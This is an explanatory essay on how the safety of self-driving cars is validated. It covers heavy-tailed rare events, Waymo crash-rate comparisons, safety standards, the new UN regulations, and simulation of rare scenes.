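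Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below some limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs data on about 96 deaths, or roughly 8.8 billion miles at the death rate for human drivers. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, quotes this mileage and adds that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover it. One participant questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. The 4,488 cars in Waymo's latest recall, driving the same way, would need about nine years.

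The rule also applies to encounters. To show that a car hits fewer than one in 100 of the horses it encounters, engineers need 300 encounters without a collision. Those would take 3 billion miles of ordinary driving, but engineers can stage them on a test track or in a simulator.

Koopman (2025) pointed out on the same mailing list that every software update, and every change in the surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after an update, so miles driven on the older software did not reveal it. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need 500 days to cover 300 million miles, and a company will normally change its software many times in that period. Engineers can test the new version on old recordings, but these contain only objects that the fleet has already encountered.

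### Few kinds of surprise or many

Developers also repair the software after each failure. How much this helps depends on how many kinds of situations the software would handle wrongly.

In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets one surprise every 100,000 miles. The first world has ten kinds of surprise and the second has 100,000. The example assumes, optimistically, that engineers can permanently fix the software for each kind after meeting it once. If a kind appears on average once every T miles, the chance that the fleet has not met it after m miles is e^(−m/T).

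| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind appears | once in 1 million miles | once in 10 billion miles |
| Miles of learning | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Share of surprises removed | more than 99.99% | 9.5% |
| Surprises afterwards | probably none | one in 110,500 miles |

In the second scenario, the fleet encounters about 10,000 surprises in a billion miles, and nearly every one is of a new kind. Even after engineers fix how the cars handle all of them, the cars are hardly safer. Eliminating 99% of the surprises would take 46 billion miles of driving.

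Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that real roads are more like the second world. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post introducing his paper on the subject, he warns that a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make cars safe enough. A distribution has a heavy tail when it contains so many rare events that their combined risk is large.

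In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he illustrates this with a lottery. A million Powerball tickets would make a large training set, but would probably contain no prize of a million dollars or more. He estimates that the chance of dying in a car crash during one mile of driving is about the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets. Each ticket has a 1 in 292 million chance, so that is about one death in 97 million miles.

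A company can estimate from its own logs which world it is in. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as wartime codebreakers, found that

rate of surprises of new kinds ≈ kinds met exactly once ÷ miles driven.

After a billion miles in the second world, the log would contain about 9,050 kinds seen only once. Dividing this count by the mileage gives one new surprise per 110,500 miles, the same as in the table. In the first world, the count would be close to zero after 10 million miles. It is hard to decide what counts as one kind, since a chain across a driveway and a chain across a car park could be one kind or two. The log also omits any surprise that nobody noticed.

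### Whether learning from examples can be enough

Some sceptics conclude that learning from examples can never make a car safe enough. Koopman points to the number of rare cases, which he calls infinite for practical purposes. He thinks that reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are reliable only on things that resemble their training examples, so a system also needs explicit knowledge that it can reason with. The two claims are separate, because a network might generalise quite well and still encounter too many unfamiliar cases.

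Put together, the argument runs as follows:

- New kinds of rare object and rare combination never run out.
- Learning to handle one kind does not help with the others.
- A car responds dangerously to any kind that it has not learned to handle.
- Therefore, learning from examples cannot make a car safe enough.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* points out that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so 30 features that are each present or absent give more than a billion. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if a road worker is holding it, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

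Most combinations don't need their own response. A car should stop for a pedestrian whether their coat is yellow or blue, but a network may not have learned that the colour is irrelevant. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones.

The calculation therefore depends heavily on the second premise. If the 100,000 kinds of surprise fall into families of 100, and a repair for one kind works for its whole family, a billion miles of learning removes nearly all the surprises instead of 9.5%. With families of ten, it removes 63%.

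Experiments give mixed results on whether training on some unusual objects helps a system recognise others. Retraining AlexNet on odd poses of some objects barely helped with other objects of the same classes. But Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector on artificially added objects such as penguins, and it then found 85% of the objects in RoadObstacle, which were different from those in its training. Koopman says a fix can fail even in the case it was designed for, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behaviour harder to remove, but says this is speculation.

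The third premise is the weakest. A car can steer around a fallen ladder without having learned anything about ladders, and it can slow down or request help when it cannot interpret a scene. Suppose 90% of surprises are solid obstacles that the car avoids without identifying them, and a fallback handles 90% of the rest. The car then mishandles one surprise every 10 million miles instead of one every 100,000, regardless of how many kinds of surprise there are.

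Those shares are invented, and the second may be optimistic. Koopman lists four things that have to go right when a car relies on a remote human:

- The car asks for help when it needs it.
- The human understands the situation, including what happened before the request.
- The human has enough time and control to resolve it.
- The human does not make a mistake that the car cannot catch.

If the four are independent, each has to go right more than 97% of the time for all of them to go right nine times in ten. The first is especially difficult because networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar things. Koopman describes once slowing down for a dog in the road because something about it looked odd. It was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he could not see. He slowed down without knowing what was wrong, and a car needs similar caution.

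Koopman accepts much of this reply. He says that robotaxis are not viable for general use without remote assistants, and he sees the companies' reliance on them as an admission that training cannot cover everything. So learning alone probably isn't enough, but no robotaxi company depends only on it. Judging whether the whole system is safe enough requires crash data.

### What crash rates show

Waymo's own analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 79% fewer injury crashes. It appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal.

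The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published a newer, independent comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and ran into the back of another vehicle at a 91% lower rate.

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but the sample there was small.

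Because robotaxi companies must report even minor scrapes, the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This could undercount Waymo's crashes, because the companies write the reports. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a language model applying a similar test rejected 47% of the crashes in which the company had named a police agency, almost always because the written account didn't mention the police. But even if Waymo's true count were double, its rate would still be about 36% lower than the human drivers' rate. The human figures are also too low, since drivers don't report around half of all crashes.

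There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but much less evidence about how they handle rare objects. At the human rate, 50 million miles would have produced about 200 crashes. Waymo's cars had 64, a reduction of 68%. Suppose they hit every object of some kind that appears once in 10 million miles. Those collisions would account for about five of the 64 crashes, and without them the reduction would have been about 70%. That difference is too small to distinguish from random variation, so a complete inability to handle the object would not be detectable from the crash rate.

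The crash total sets an upper limit on how often unusual objects led to reportable crashes. Even if all 64 crashes had involved an unusual object, that would be one in about 780,000 miles. If the cars met such an object every 100,000 miles, they would have met about 500 and got through at least 87% of them without a reportable crash.

Results by type of crash look more promising, but they don't show whether driverless cars are better at recognising rare objects. Hitting debris or a pole is usually a single-vehicle crash, and IIHS found 85% fewer of these. Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and found that the single-vehicle share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers. But people often have such crashes because they are drunk, tired or speeding, and a driverless car can avoid those crashes without being any better at recognising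 objects.

Crash data also omit failures that end without a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports both the IIHS result and a letter that the head of NHTSA sent to the industry the same month. He complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, and of cars that failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The IIHS result and his complaint can both be accurate, since emergency scenes make up a tiny share of the miles driven. The IIHS figures also end before Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers.

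An average can also hide who is harmed. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a scenario in which every car is autonomous and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the dead are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran a red light. Few people would accept such cars, although they would save 30,000 lives a year. Koopman stresses that he does not expect this to happen. It is easier to believe that the remaining deaths would fall mostly on people who look unusual to the software, such as wheelchair users or road workers.

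### What the standards require

In the Tempe crash, Uber's system reported no sensor faults. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers this kind of danger, in which a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. It sorts situations into four groups according to whether they are known or unknown, and hazardous or not. Developers have to make the known hazards acceptably safe, then search for unknown ones, such as a bent bollard that no car has yet hit, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

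The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. A company that claims its cars avoid objects they cannot identify might support this with track tests using objects absent from the training data. An assessor can ask whether those tests covered holes, glass and hanging chains. Philip Koopman, who describes himself as the standard's primary author in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) to Congress, has a stake in this approach.

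ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies a similar approach to the machine-learned parts of a vehicle. Developers have to specify what the training and test data must contain, look for gaps, and keep monitoring the system in use. This resembles the method that EASA and Daedalean developed for aircraft, and is similarly weak on conditions that nobody listed.

None of the three sets a required number of miles or a list of objects that a car must handle, and none has an equivalent of aviation's one failure in a billion hours. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise the industry's standards more generally for concentrating on known hazards. This criticism applies less to ISO 21448, which has a category for unknown hazards. But searching for unknown hazards does not by itself show how many are left.

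The United Nations forum for vehicle rules also took up the safety case in two regulations on automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their virtual tests are credible, and monitor their vehicles in service. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. No crash statistics exist for competent drivers who meet a loose horse, but regulators can apply this test to single events. Exponent made a similar comparison when it accepted that, after the San Francisco collision, an attentive driver would not have driven on without checking.

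Draft UN Regulation No. 185, one of the rules, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) issued its legal notice on 30 July and gave countries six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, describes the rules as a beginning "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology.

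### Simulating rare scenes

Developers can't wait for their cars to encounter 300 loose horses, so they simulate the encounters. In February 2026 Waymo described a world model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The program generates artificial driving scenes, so an engineer can request one and see how the driving software responds. Many simulators are trained only on a company's own recordings, but Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied collection of video. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that the model can therefore show things the fleet has never encountered, including a tornado and snow on a road lined with palm trees.

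The model generates lidar data as well as camera images. Errors are most likely in the lidar data, because ordinary video contains no laser echoes and the model has to estimate what the lidar would have measured. If it generates a clean row of echoes from a thin chain, the simulated car will stop for a chain that a real lidar might miss. Engineers can compare the simulated echoes with real ones from chains on a test track, but they can't run the same check for a tornado.

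When engineers write each simulated scene by hand, they test only what they can imagine. One way to avoid this limit is to simulate traffic with realistic variety and wait for something to go wrong. *TeraSim* (2025) did this with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 test runs. Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver, and the runs exposed dangerous events that nobody had scripted.

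*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills, crashed about once every 330 miles, and failed in ways the testers had not known about.

These results only partly answer the objection. *TeraSim* gave the planning software the true position of every object, so the test could not reveal any misrecognition. The surprises came from ordinary traffic moving in unusual ways, and randomly generated traffic will not include a horse unless the simulator contains horses. Failures are also much easier to find in a system that crashes every few hundred miles than in one that goes hundreds of thousands of miles between reportable crashes.

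A generator trained on general video is less limited by its designers' imagination, because it can add details that nobody requested. Koopman expects generated scenes to help with some unusual combinations but doubts that they will be enough, since a statistical model is least reliable about rare things. Engineers also cannot simply count simulated miles towards the 300 million. If a car drives a billion miles in a simulator with ten kinds of surprise, they learn that it can handle those ten, but not how many other kinds are on the road.

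A model's ability to generate a rare scene doesn't show that a car can handle it. In February 2026, Waymo's model could generate a flooded residential area, according to The Decoder. In April, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected standing water, slowed down and drove into it.
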